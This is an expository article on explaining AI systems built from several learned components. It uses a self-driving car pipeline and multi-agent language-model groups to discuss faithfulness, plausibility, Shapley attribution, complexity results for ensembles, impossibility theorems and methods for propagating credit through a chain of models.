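# Explaining AI systems made of many learned components: faithfulness and scale

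## What it takes to explain a system of several learned components

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems consist of several learned components. A learned component is a separately identifiable part that has its own inputs and outputs and acquired its behaviour from data. A self-driving car is the usual example. In a simple design, a detector turns camera images into a list of nearby objects, a predictor turns the list into a forecast of where each object will be over the next few seconds, and a planner turns the forecast into steering and braking. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to tell people why such systems behave as they do. Suppose a car of this design hits a pedestrian who was carrying an armful of packages across the road, and an investigator wants to know why the car did not stop.

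Each component's behavior has its own explanation. The packages hid the pedestrian's outline, so the detector listed an unknown object instead of a person. Unknown objects in the predictor's training data were mostly bins and parked trailers, so the predictor forecast that this one would stay at the edge of the lane. The planner therefore weighed a small risk of clipping an unknown object against a large risk of a collision with a second car close behind, and driving on scored better. These explanations may all be true, but the car as a whole drove on because a wrong label coincided with traffic behind, and either a correct label or an empty road behind would have made it brake. To establish that, the investigator needs to know something the three separate explanations don't include, which is what the planner would have done with a list that the detector never produced.

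The example is adapted from Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (2024). In the original, the investigator asks the car, "why didn't you stop?" The first answer is about the car behind, and the investigator has to ask further to learn that the image-processing component failed. Winikoff also describes a harder version, in which no single component makes the decision not to stop. The sensing component detects the obstacle but rules out stopping because of the car behind, a rule-based component rejects a change of lane, and a planner then selects a collision at reduced speed as the least bad option. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a real case in which a Tesla's perception component misclassified a white trailer as sky, and the error passed from component to component until the car crashed. The survey counts the resulting death as the first related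 to an automated driving system.

### Pipelines, jointly trained systems and groups of agents

The car described so far is a pipeline, in which the output of one component is the input of another, and its engineers trained each component separately on its own task. They therefore fixed in advance the meaning of the intermediate outputs, which pass between components. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists this as a main strength of the design because an engineer can trace a malfunction to its source, even in software as elaborate as that of Stanley, a driverless desert racer of the 2000s with around thirty modules in six layers. The drawback is that a fixed format loses information. Detectors commonly reduce each moving object to a three-dimensional box, and the planner cannot recover whatever the box leaves out. *Joint Perception and Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds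 that pipelines rarely pass on uncertainty. If the detector in the example was nearly undecided between "person" and "unknown", the list may contain only the winning label. Even an accurate explanation of the planner will then omit the detector's uncertainty, because the planner never received it.

In a jointly trained system, engineers train the components together on the final task, so that each can adapt to the others. The best-known driving example is UniAD, a 2023 system that organises detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the plan the car follows. During training, errors in the plan are used to adjust the detector as well as the planner. When *DualAD* (2024) built a new perception design into UniAD and a similar system, perception became slightly worse under joint training, as it had in UniAD, because the training favoured prediction and planning. This shows that the detector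 no longer serves detection alone, although it does not show that the detector's boxes have come to mean something else. The label on an intermediate output is therefore a hypothesis about its content that has to be checked.

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that it may be unclear which component made a jointly trained system succeed, and that its faults can be harder to find than a pipeline's. Joint training also allows shortcuts, such as a planner that relies on the car's own motion and its route while making little use of the cameras. But joint training need not make a system unreadable. Guan and colleagues point out that engineers can train everything together and still keep explicit lists of objects or candidate paths inside the running system. An architecture diagram is weak evidence of whether components were trained jointly,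 since, as they also note, a system that looks modular from outside may have had its components adjusted to one another all along.

Groups of language-model agents are more loosely organised still. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a large language model as its reasoning core and surrounds it with memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback. In a group, specialised agents split a task and exchange results. For example, one may plan a change to a program, another write it and a third test it. Their intermediate outputs are mostly free text, and the route through the group can differ from one run to the next. The group can fail even when each agent works acceptably alone, because every agent acts on a partial view and agents can produce new failures as they adapt to one another (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed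 LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). Looking for a single cause can be misguided here too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failed run because several causes can interact to produce it.

### Faithful, plausible and informative explanations

Any of these systems can be explained in two ways. Researchers compute a post-hoc explanation after training, without changing the model. A common method differentiates the output with respect to the input, assuming that a pixel matters if changing it slightly would change the output a lot. An intrinsic explanation is part of how the system computes its output. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives decision trees as the classical example. It also describes a network that answers a question by assembling small sub-networks into a readable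 program, such as find, then filter, then take the largest number. Each sub-network is still as opaque as any other network, and there is little guarantee that the one labelled "filter" actually filters. Similarly, the car's object list is an intrinsic explanation of its braking if the planner works from the list and each entry represents what it is labelled as, but the list doesn't explain how the detector produced the entries.

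The quality of an explanation depends on at least three properties, which people easily confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what actually produced the behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

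Research on self-driving cars shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one network to control a vehicle from dashboard video and a second to produce sentences such as "because the light is red". Paid annotators wrote the training sentences. They watched nearly 7,000 videos of human drivers and, in the role of a driving instructor, described what each driver was doing and why. They had no access to the drivers' reasons or the controller's computation. In one version, which Kim and colleagues call a rationalization, the second network receives the controller's output and selects its own regions of the image to describe. Such a network could caption the collision in the running example with "the car continues because the road is clear". This would sound right even though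 the detector had registered an object and the traffic behind was the deciding factor. Kim and colleagues also built versions that tie the sentence to the image regions the controller used. This brings the sentence closer to the controller's computation, but the training sentences are still human guesses, and Kim and colleagues note that nobody can collect the controller's true reasons to train on.

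At the other extreme, an engineer could answer the investigator by printing every parameter and every internal value of the three components for the seconds before impact. This explanation is perfectly faithful, since those numbers did produce the behaviour, but it is useless to almost anyone. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) treats this as the limiting case of "do nothing", in which a network taken as a model of itself is accurate by construction but has no terms that an outsider understands. The paper also describes making internal values readable with a decoder, a small extra model that translates them into statements. A decoder shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, the screen in the car might display "pedestrian, 40 per cent" from a decoder attached to the detector, even though the planner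 never received that figure.

The printout lacks informativeness, meaning how much an explanation helps its reader to predict, repair or judge the system. An explanation can be informative without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, though the highlights reflect nothing of how the classifier works. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Neither does approval by human judges, who would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. Testing faithfulness usually requires changing something and recording whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Jacovi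 and Goldberg apply the requirement to intrinsic explanations as well, so a claim that a design is interpretable also needs verification. They doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, since any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, established for particular tasks or particular regions of input.

### Who needs the explanation

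A faithful explanation can be informative for one purpose and not for another. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, show this with a simulated car that crashes on a track with obstacles. They remove obstacles, rerun the simulation and record whether the same crash occurs. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash on their own. Removing only obstacle 3 from the full scene does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, though those two alone would not cause it. An engineer needs the set {3, 5, 6} to produce more examples of the failure and the set {1, 3} to avoid it, and neither set follows from the other. Both explanations are faithful, in that interventions confirm them. They describe the scene and treat the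 controller as a black box, so they would not identify the component to repair, but the same distinction applies to components. In the running example, restoring the correct label would have prevented the collision, but the wrong label alone, on an empty road, would not have caused it.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) builds this dependence into its definition, under which a system is explainable only relative to a target group and a goal. The explanation may come from a different system. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, sort the people concerned into technical groups, regulators (with whom they place insurers) and end-users, including pedestrians. An engineer needs an explanation to find the change that will keep a failure from recurring. A regulator needs one to establish whether the car met the applicable standards and, if not, who is accountable.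 A user needs one to judge when to rely on the car and when to take over or keep clear. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a simple account should satisfy a passenger, while an engineer needs enough detail to debug the car. Only 67 of the 135 papers reviewed in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) specified whom their explanations were for.

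### From explained parts to an explained whole

Winikoff's central claim in 2024 was that explanation research concentrates on single components, such as one machine-learning model or one decision-making module, and that explaining components is necessary but not sufficient for explaining systems. Winikoff cites a 2019 review of explainable agents and robots as evidence of this focus on single components, and proposes a design that gives every component its own explainer. Omeiza and colleagues had remarked in 2021 that a large literature explained single neurons or networks, while only a handful of works explained an entire system such as a vehicle. These are informed judgements rather than fresh counts of the literature, but they agree, and Zhu and colleagues still described much the same gap in 2026.

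Zhu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a complete set of component explanations would explain the whole system. An investigator might have a map of the pixels that mattered to perception, a set of weights over the words that mattered to a language model, and a log of the actions that followed. These are in different units, and no rule converts importance in pixels into importance in words. Their conclusion that system behaviour "cannot be reduced" to component explanations is stronger than this argument supports, since a sufficiently detailed account of every component and every connection would determine what the system does. Their doubt is still justified in practice, because the explanations that people compute are far less detailed. They typically cover one component on the input it received, whereas the investigator is asking about inputs it might have received.

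The difficulty may grow with scale, which can mean three things. One is the number of components, which increases when engineers add a map reader and a traffic-light classifier to the car. The number of connections and combinations to examine then rises faster than the number of components. Yaacov and colleagues note that computing causal explanations exactly quickly becomes intractable as the number of inputs grows, so they approximate them.

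A system's components can also get larger while the connections between them stay the same. Roy and colleagues mean this kind of growth when they list scalability among the requirements for an explanation method, which should be straightforward to apply to a network of any size. Decoders meet this requirement well, but dissecting networks by hand meets it poorly, because many hours of work often explain only a handful of neurons or circuits.

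Finally, runs can become longer. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a perception error at one step constrains reasoning two steps later, affects the choice of a tool two steps after that, and causes a visible failure only at the seventh step. An explanation of the seventh step can be correct and still miss the original error. The remedy is to keep a trace, a record of what each component received and produced, but Winikoff warns that a complete trace could be very large. Success at one kind of scale implies little about the others. For example, a decoder that works on a network of any size may not help connect the failure at the seventh step to the original error.

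### Dividing an outcome among contributors

A popular form of explanation gives each contributor a number for its part in the outcome. Such a division is an attribution, and the contributors may be inputs, components or steps. The most widely used rule is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games and underlies the software method SHAP. It averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which contributors can join. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ contributors, and let $v(S)$ be the outcome when only the members of the subset $S$ are present. The share of contributor $i$ is

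$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds when it joins the members of $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly those members come before $i$.

An example with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose the planner's braking, in arbitrary units, depends on whether it receives an object's position and whether it receives the label "person". With neither, braking is 0. Position alone gives 1, the label alone gives 0 because the planner doesn't know where the object is, and both together give 2. If position is added first, it contributes 1 and the label then contributes 1. If the label is added first, it contributes 0 and position then contributes 2. Each input's share is its average contribution over the two orders, which is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for position and (1 + 0)/2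 = 0.5 for the label. The shares sum to 2, the braking with both inputs.

The label receives credit even though it produces no braking on its own, because the rule gives each input half of the one unit of braking that arises only from the combination. This convention is reasonable, but it loses information. A different planner, in which position alone gives 1.5, the label alone gives 0.5 and both give 2, has the same shares without any interaction. An engineer who saw only the shares could not tell which planner was in the car, and so could not predict whether losing the label would reduce braking to 1, as in the first planner, or to 1.5, as in the second.

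A further problem with applying the rule to components, raised by Zhu and colleagues, is that most subsets of a pipeline are undefined or fail trivially, since a planner without perception has nothing to plan from. The formula still works when subsets fail trivially. If the car drives correctly (outcome 1) only when the detector, predictor and planner are all present, and every smaller subset gives 0, each component receives one third. But any three indispensable parts would receive the same shares, so the result does not help find the faulty one. Undefined subsets are a more serious problem, because someone has to decide what "absent" means. An engineer could replace the detector's list with an empty list, an average one or the output of an older detector, and the planner might drive on in one case and brake in another. Each choice gives a different $v$ and possibly different shares for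 the same collision. The number of subsets also doubles with every added component, from 8 for the three-part car to more than a billion for thirty modules like Stanley's.

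## Mathematical limits on explaining combined models

Even when there are too many subsets to evaluate one by one, a shortcut may make an exact attribution possible. For a linear regression, for example, a computer can calculate exact Shapley values without evaluating each subset. Computational complexity theory studies when such shortcuts can exist, and it provides a definition of interpretability that doesn't depend on human understanding. A class of models is computationally interpretable, for a given type of explanation, if a computer can efficiently produce that explanation for every model in the class. Linear models with a thousand weights may meet this definition even though nobody could keep all the weights in mind.

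*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition, taken from a 2020 paper by Barceló and others, to ensembles, which are sets of models that receive the same input and vote on the output. The members may be decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions that end in an answer, or linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and output yes if the total reaches a threshold. Ensembles are simpler than the car's pipeline because no member depends on another's output, and each member may be easy to explain alone. This makes them a clean test of whether combining models in itself makes explanation harder.

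### Explanations as questions for a computer

Suppose the car's planner followed a rule with three yes-or-no inputs: whether an object is ahead, whether its label is "person", and whether another car is close behind. The planner brakes if an object is ahead and either its label is "person" or no car is close behind. In the collision, an object was ahead, its label was not "person", and a car was close behind, so the planner did not brake.

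A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that, when held at their actual values, determines the output regardless of the other inputs' values. Here the missing label and the car behind are a sufficient reason only together. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that can change the output if their values change while the rest stay the same. The label and the car behind are each a contrastive reason on their own. The two sets of obstacles that Yaacov and colleagues found for their simulated crash were of these two types.

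Bassan and colleagues turn these notions into computational problems that take a model and an input. The problems include checking whether a given set is a sufficient reason and deciding whether a sufficient or contrastive reason exists with at most $d$ inputs. Another is to compute the share of cases in which the output stays the same when only some inputs are fixed. For example, with only the label fixed at "not a person", the planner still fails to brake in three of the four combinations of the other two inputs. The last problem is to compute the Shapley value of an input. By convention, they treat the inputs outside a subset as "absent" by letting them vary independently and averaging the output.

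With three inputs, anyone can list all eight combinations. What matters to theorists is how the work grows. Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, count as tractable. Beyond them lie several classes:

- NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a proof of yes is quick to check. To confirm a contrastive reason, it is enough to change the named inputs as proposed and run the model.
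- coNP contains questions for which a proof of no is quick to check. One combination of the remaining inputs that alters the output refutes a claimed sufficient reason.
- $\Sigma_2^P$ adds a second layer, as in "is there a small set such that every combination of the other inputs leaves the output alone?"
- #P contains counting problems, such as how many combinations preserve the output.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of these classes' complete problems. Most theorists believe none exists, but this is a conjecture (usually written P ≠ NP for the first class), and the hardness results below depend on it.

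### Single models and ensembles compared

Bassan and colleagues combine new proofs with earlier results to compare single models with ensembles of the same type.

| Question | One decision tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear classifier | Ensemble of linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a contrastive reason of at most $d$ inputs? | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
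| Is there a sufficient reason of at most $d$ inputs? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| What share of cases preserves the output? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What is the input's Shapley value? | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Every question in the table becomes harder to answer when trees are combined. Combining linear classifiers makes the first three questions intractable, and the last two are already intractable for a single linear classifier. The table also shows that a model's interpretability depends on the question. The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a single linear classifier but hard for a single tree, while Shapley values are easy to compute for the tree but hard for the linear classifier.

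Neural networks have no such gap. Engineers can rewrite an ensemble of networks as one larger network in polynomial time by placing the networks side by side and adding a final layer that counts their votes. However, all five questions are already intractable for a single network. The same reasoning applies to the car if its detector, predictor and planner are networks and the steps between them are ordinary network operations. The whole chain is then one long network, and explaining it is a larger instance of a problem that was already intractable for each part.

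### Tiny members and pairs of linear classifiers

Bassan and colleagues prove that making every member of an ensemble very small does not keep the ensemble explainable, for any of the five questions. To illustrate the idea, an ensemble can be built from a list of $n$ conditions that name three inputs each, such as "object ahead, not a person, car behind". Each condition gets a small tree that outputs yes only when the condition holds, and another $n-1$ trees always output yes. The ensemble has $2n-1$ members and needs $n$ votes for a majority, so it outputs yes exactly when at least one condition holds.

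The empty set is a sufficient reason for a yes exactly when the ensemble outputs yes on every possible input. Checking this means determining whether the trees' conditions together cover every case, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. Each tree uses at most three inputs and is easy to read, so the difficulty comes entirely from the vote.

Combining even two linear classifiers can make a model computationally hard to analyze. Suppose each input feature switches a whole number on or off, and each classifier adds up the numbers that are on. One classifier can test whether the total is at least $T$, and the other whether it is at most $T$. Both output yes only if the total is exactly $T$. Deciding whether any input does this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

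The published proof reverses this idea because its voting rule counts a tie as yes. The first classifier outputs yes when the total is below $T$, and the second when it is above $T$. Both output no only when the total is exactly $T$. Any other total gives one yes and one no, which counts as yes. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6, with $T=9$. With everything switched off, the total is 0 and the output is yes. The empty set is not a sufficient reason for this output, because switching on 3 and 6 gives 9 and changes the output to no. With $T=10$, the empty set is a sufficient reason, because no combination adds up to 10. The number of combinations doubles with each added number, from eight for three numbers to more than a billion billion for sixty.

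The proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete uses five linear classifiers, but two are already enough to make the problem intractable, because it includes checking whether the empty set of inputs is a sufficient reason. The subset-sum problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If they are small, a computer can keep a table of the totals reached so far and extend it one number at a time. Explaining a pair of linear classifiers with small whole-number weights can therefore remain tractable, at least for checking sufficient reasons and finding contrastive ones.

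Small ensembles of trees are easier to explain. A tree with $m$ leaves, or end points, sorts all possible inputs into $m$ groups. With $k$ trees there are at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves, and every input in the same combination receives the same output, so a computer can work through the combinations instead of the inputs. Three trees with 50 leaves each give at most 125,000 combinations, but ten such trees can give nearly $10^{17}$, so an algorithm that is polynomial for a fixed number of trees can still be impractical. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree, but a computer can still find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones when explanation matters, which is useful if an engineer can choose between them without losing accuracy.

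### What an exact attribution leaves open

With unlimited time, a computer could calculate exact Shapley values for any of these ensembles, but a user might still be unable to conclude much from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the example and its average output on a baseline (one or more reference inputs). It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution is the same as it would be for that input's function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the example.

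The user wants to know how the output would respond if one input changed within a certain range around its present value. The theorem assumes that this input can vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow simple bent lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution to distinguish two kinds of behaviour inside the range satisfies

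$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

No test based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between specificity and sensitivity than guessing. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second, each measured on the model for which it is lowest. A coin flip, for example, achieves one half for both.

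A planner with a single input shows why. Suppose the input is the detector's confidence that the object is a person, which is currently 0.6 and has a baseline of 0.1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the braking at 0.6 minus the braking at 0.1. If braking is 1 at both points, the attribution is 0. In one possible planner, braking dips to 0.5 midway between these points and is rising again at 0.6. In a second, it climbs to 1.5 midway and is falling at 0.6, and in a third it is constant. If confidence increased slightly, the first planner would brake harder, the second would brake less, and the third would brake the same amount, yet all three have the same attribution. The general proof constructs a model with any desired attribution and any desired behaviour near the example.

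The theorem does not apply to a user who knows more about the model. If an engineer knew that braking never decreases as confidence rises, an attribution of 0 would show that braking is constant between 0.1 and 0.6. The theorem also does not apply to every method. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the example, reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes.

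For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1 per cent change in the output when the input rises by up to 5 per cent. By their formula, five random trials detect such a change with a probability of about 92 per cent, and without false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and they estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs. This may be practical for a planner that reads a short object list, but an engineer could not vary every pixel of a camera image in this way.

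The theorem is a worst-case result, so attributions might still be more reliable on trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The models were small and the tests specific, but the results suggest that the problem is not limited to contrived functions.

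Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different definition. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models still possible after the user sees the output and the explanation. They measure complexity by, roughly, how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. This definition is narrower than being helpful to a reader. By this definition, gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, because the slope at one point barely constrains the function elsewhere. SHAP is also not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. A Shapley value for a single tree can therefore be quick to compute, as the table shows, but rule out very little.

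Explanations become informative again when the model is known to be simple, for example a shallow tree or a function with small slopes and little curvature, or when the developer guarantees that the explanation holds across a whole region of inputs instead of at one point. Günther and colleagues conclude that auditors should ask for such guarantees along with the explanation. A regulator who receives only attributions for the seconds before a car crash has no mathematical basis for inferring what the car would have done in a slightly different scene.

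Comparing several methods or models does not easily overcome these limits. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that methods which satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement between two of them is weak confirmation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, concludes that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the inputs carry overlapping information. Suppose one training run produces a car that relies mainly on its camera, and another produces an equally accurate car that relies mainly on its radar. A ranking that stays the same for both cars must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two sensors unranked.

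### How errors could accumulate along a chain

These theorems treat the system as a single function. An investigator more often has a separate explanation for each component and reads them in sequence. Suppose there are five components, each explanation is correct in 90 per cent of runs, and errors occur independently. All five are then correct with probability

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59.$$

The 90 per cent rate is assumed for illustration, not measured. With thirty components, all the explanations would be correct in about 4 per cent of runs. With five components, each explanation would need to be correct in about 98 per cent of runs for all five to be correct in 90 per cent.

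Independence is rarely a safe assumption. The same fog can obscure an object from the detector and leave the predictor with an unfamiliar track, and if an engineer uses one explanation method throughout, its defects recur in the explanation of every component. Without independence, the 90 per cent figure only implies that all five explanations are correct in between 50 and 90 per cent of runs. The lower limit applies if no two errors occur in the same run, and the upper limit if they always occur together. The 59 per cent figure, which assumes independence, is therefore near the lower limit.

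But clustered errors can make explanations less reliable in the runs that matter most. Suppose one run in ten takes place in fog, and each of five components' explanations is correct 96 per cent of the time in clear weather and 36 per cent of the time in fog. Each component's average is still 90 per cent. All five explanations are correct together in about 73 per cent of all runs, but in fewer than 1 per cent of foggy ones. If crashes happen mostly in fog, at least one explanation will be wrong in most of the crashes an investigator studies. To measure how often all the explanations are correct together, engineers should therefore check them on the same runs, including runs that ended in failure, instead of multiplying averages from separate tests.

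### Worst cases, votes and pipelines

A hardness proof shows that no method is fast on every model of a given type, assuming the usual conjectures, but the model in a particular car may still be easy to explain. Despite the worst-case results, researchers have translated tree ensembles into logical formulas and used automated solvers to compute explanations with guarantees. The strict definition of a sufficient reason also covers every combination of inputs, including lists of objects that would never occur on a road. An engineer may care only about realistic scenes, and restricting the explanation to those may make it easier or harder to compute.

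*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that explaining a model's behaviour averaged over a fixed dataset can be much easier computationally than explaining a single prediction. For the averaged kind, fixing an additional input never makes a set of inputs less sufficient. A computer can therefore start with all the inputs and discard them one at a time until no more can be removed, which takes polynomial time even for neural networks. For a single prediction, fixing one more input can make the output less likely to hold, so this procedure offers no guarantee, and the problem remains NP-hard. The paper also proves that no bounded approximation to the smallest explanation of a single prediction is possible. It is therefore easier to find out which inputs a planner generally depends on than why it failed to brake on one occasion.

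The results on voting also apply only partly to pipelines. The closest case that Bassan and colleagues (2025) discuss is a stacked ensemble, in which a further model receives the members' outputs and makes the final decision. Their hardness results still hold if this model can count votes, so some systems of just three components, with two linear classifiers feeding a third model, are intractable to explain. Not every pipeline is intractable, however. If a detector passes on only one of ten labels, an engineer can explain how the planner uses the label by trying all ten, although explaining how the detector chose it may remain infeasible. The proofs assume a fixed function with a fixed list of inputs, so they apply even less directly to groups of language-model agents, whose route can change between runs.

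## Calculating how inputs contribute through a chain of models

When engineers cannot compute an exact attribution for a whole system, they can approximate one by explaining each component separately and combining the results. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) describes such a method, G-DeepSHAP. It starts from the final output, divides the credit among the last component's inputs, and passes each share back to the component that produced that input, until all the credit reaches the raw inputs. This gives a rule for converting importance in one component's units into importance in another's when the components exchange numbers, though the rule is not always accurate. Zhu and colleagues' objection that no such rule exists therefore applies only partly.

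### Passing credit backwards

The method compares the input under investigation, $x^e$, with a baseline input, $x^b$. For the car, the baseline might be an empty road. The whole chain of $k$ components is the composition

$$f_k(x)=(h_k\circ\cdots\circ h_1)(x),$$

where $h_1$ runs first and $f_i(x)$ is the output of component $i$ when $x$ enters the chain. A component may have several outputs. Let $\Delta_{i,s}$ be the difference between output $s$ of component $i$ on the actual input and the same output on the baseline.

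The engineer first explains each component alone. Let $\phi_{i,rs}$ be the part of $\Delta_{i,s}$ that comes from the component's own input $r$. These parts must be complete, a condition that Chen and colleagues call efficiency:

$$\sum_r \phi_{i,rs}=\Delta_{i,s}.$$

Shapley values satisfy efficiency, and exact methods compute them quickly for linear models and sets of trees whose outputs are plain sums. The hard cases in Bassan and colleagues' table apply a threshold or a vote to such sums. For neural networks, Chen and colleagues use DeepLIFT, an approximation that also satisfies efficiency.

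Credit then moves back one component at a time. If $\psi_{i+1,s}$ is the credit that output $s$ of component $i$ has received for the final outcome, the component's input $r$ receives

$$\psi_{i,r}=\sum_s \phi_{i,rs}\,\frac{\psi_{i+1,s}}{\Delta_{i,s}}.$$

The fraction is the credit per unit of change in the intermediate output. Chen and colleagues call this the generalised rescale rule, and set the fraction to zero wherever an intermediate output did not change. Summing the credit over all inputs $r$ cancels $\Delta_{i,s}$, so the total stays the same at every stage and equals $f_k(x^e)-f_k(x^b)$.

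### Correct totals and inexact shares

Suppose the car's detector combines a camera reading $a$ and a radar reading $b$ into an obstacle score, $z=2a+b$, and the planner brakes with force $y=\max(0,z-3)$. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, the score is 5 and the braking force is 2. When both readings are at their baseline of zero, the score and the braking force are also zero. The score is the planner's only input, so it receives all 2 units of credit, or 0.4 per unit of score. The camera contributed 4 units of the score and the radar 1, so the rule gives the camera 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 units of credit and the radar 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

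To find the exact Shapley values, an engineer treats the two components as a single function. The camera alone gives a score of 4 and braking of 1, while the radar alone gives a score of 1 and no braking. The camera adds 1 to the braking if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 1.5, which leaves 0.5 for the radar. Both pairs of shares sum to 2, so an engineer can't tell from the total which pair is exact. The rule's shares are inexact because it gives every unit of score equal credit, although the first three units produced no braking. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), an earlier workshop paper by Chen, Lundberg and Lee, describes this step as "clearly an approximation". The same problem arises inside a single neural network when DeepLIFT passes credit between layers in a similar way, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature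 attributions* (2022) classes DeepLIFT's estimates as biased.

An error of 0.1 may not matter, but the rule can also miss an influence completely. Suppose an object ahead adds 5 to the score and a car close behind subtracts 3. The score is 2, and the planner does not brake. It would not brake on the empty road of the baseline either, so the output has not changed and the rule gives both inputs zero. The exact values also sum to zero, but they are 1 for the object and −1 for the car behind, because the object alone would have caused 2 units of braking and the car behind prevented them. This problem arises whenever an investigator asks why a car did not brake and the baseline is a scene in which it would not have braked either.

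A second rule, RevealCancel, puts the inputs that raise the score in one group and those that lower it in another. It calculates exact Shapley values for the two groups, then divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions to the score. In this case each group has one member, so the result is exact. The rule would not correct the shares of the camera and the radar, because both raise the score and so belong to the same group. More groups would allow a closer approximation, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. Chen and colleagues use the simpler rescale rule in their 2022 experiments.

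### Contributions that cancel

The sign of an attribution matters when an input reaches the output by more than one route. Suppose one component computes $p=a+b$, another computes $q=a-b$, and a third adds them to give $y=p+q$. The output is then $2a$, which does not depend on $b$. With $a=2$, $b=1$ and a baseline of zero, $p$ is 3, $q$ is 1 and $y$ is 4.

People often report importance without its sign, for example as the brightness of a pixel in a heat map. Without signs, $b$ has an importance of 1 for $p$ and 1 for $q$, and both $p$ and $q$ matter to $y$. Adding these scores gives $b$ an importance of 2 and $a$ an importance of 4, so $b$ receives a third of the total despite having no effect on $y$. This happens even though the explanation of each component is correct. The rescale rule avoids the mistake by keeping the signs. $b$ contributes 1 through $p$ and −1 through $q$, which sum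 to zero, and $a$ receives all 4 units.

However, the rule fails on the same chain when $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Then $p$ is 2 and $q$ is 0, which is also its baseline value. The rule sets the fraction for $q$ to zero, so the contributions of 1 from $a$ and −1 from $b$ through $q$ are lost. Each input receives 1, but the correct values are 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. If $b$ were 0.99, the rule would be exact again. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the preprint of the 2022 paper, contains a proof that the rule is exact for chains of linear components, but the proof divides by the change in each intermediate output, so it does not cover cases where that change is zero.

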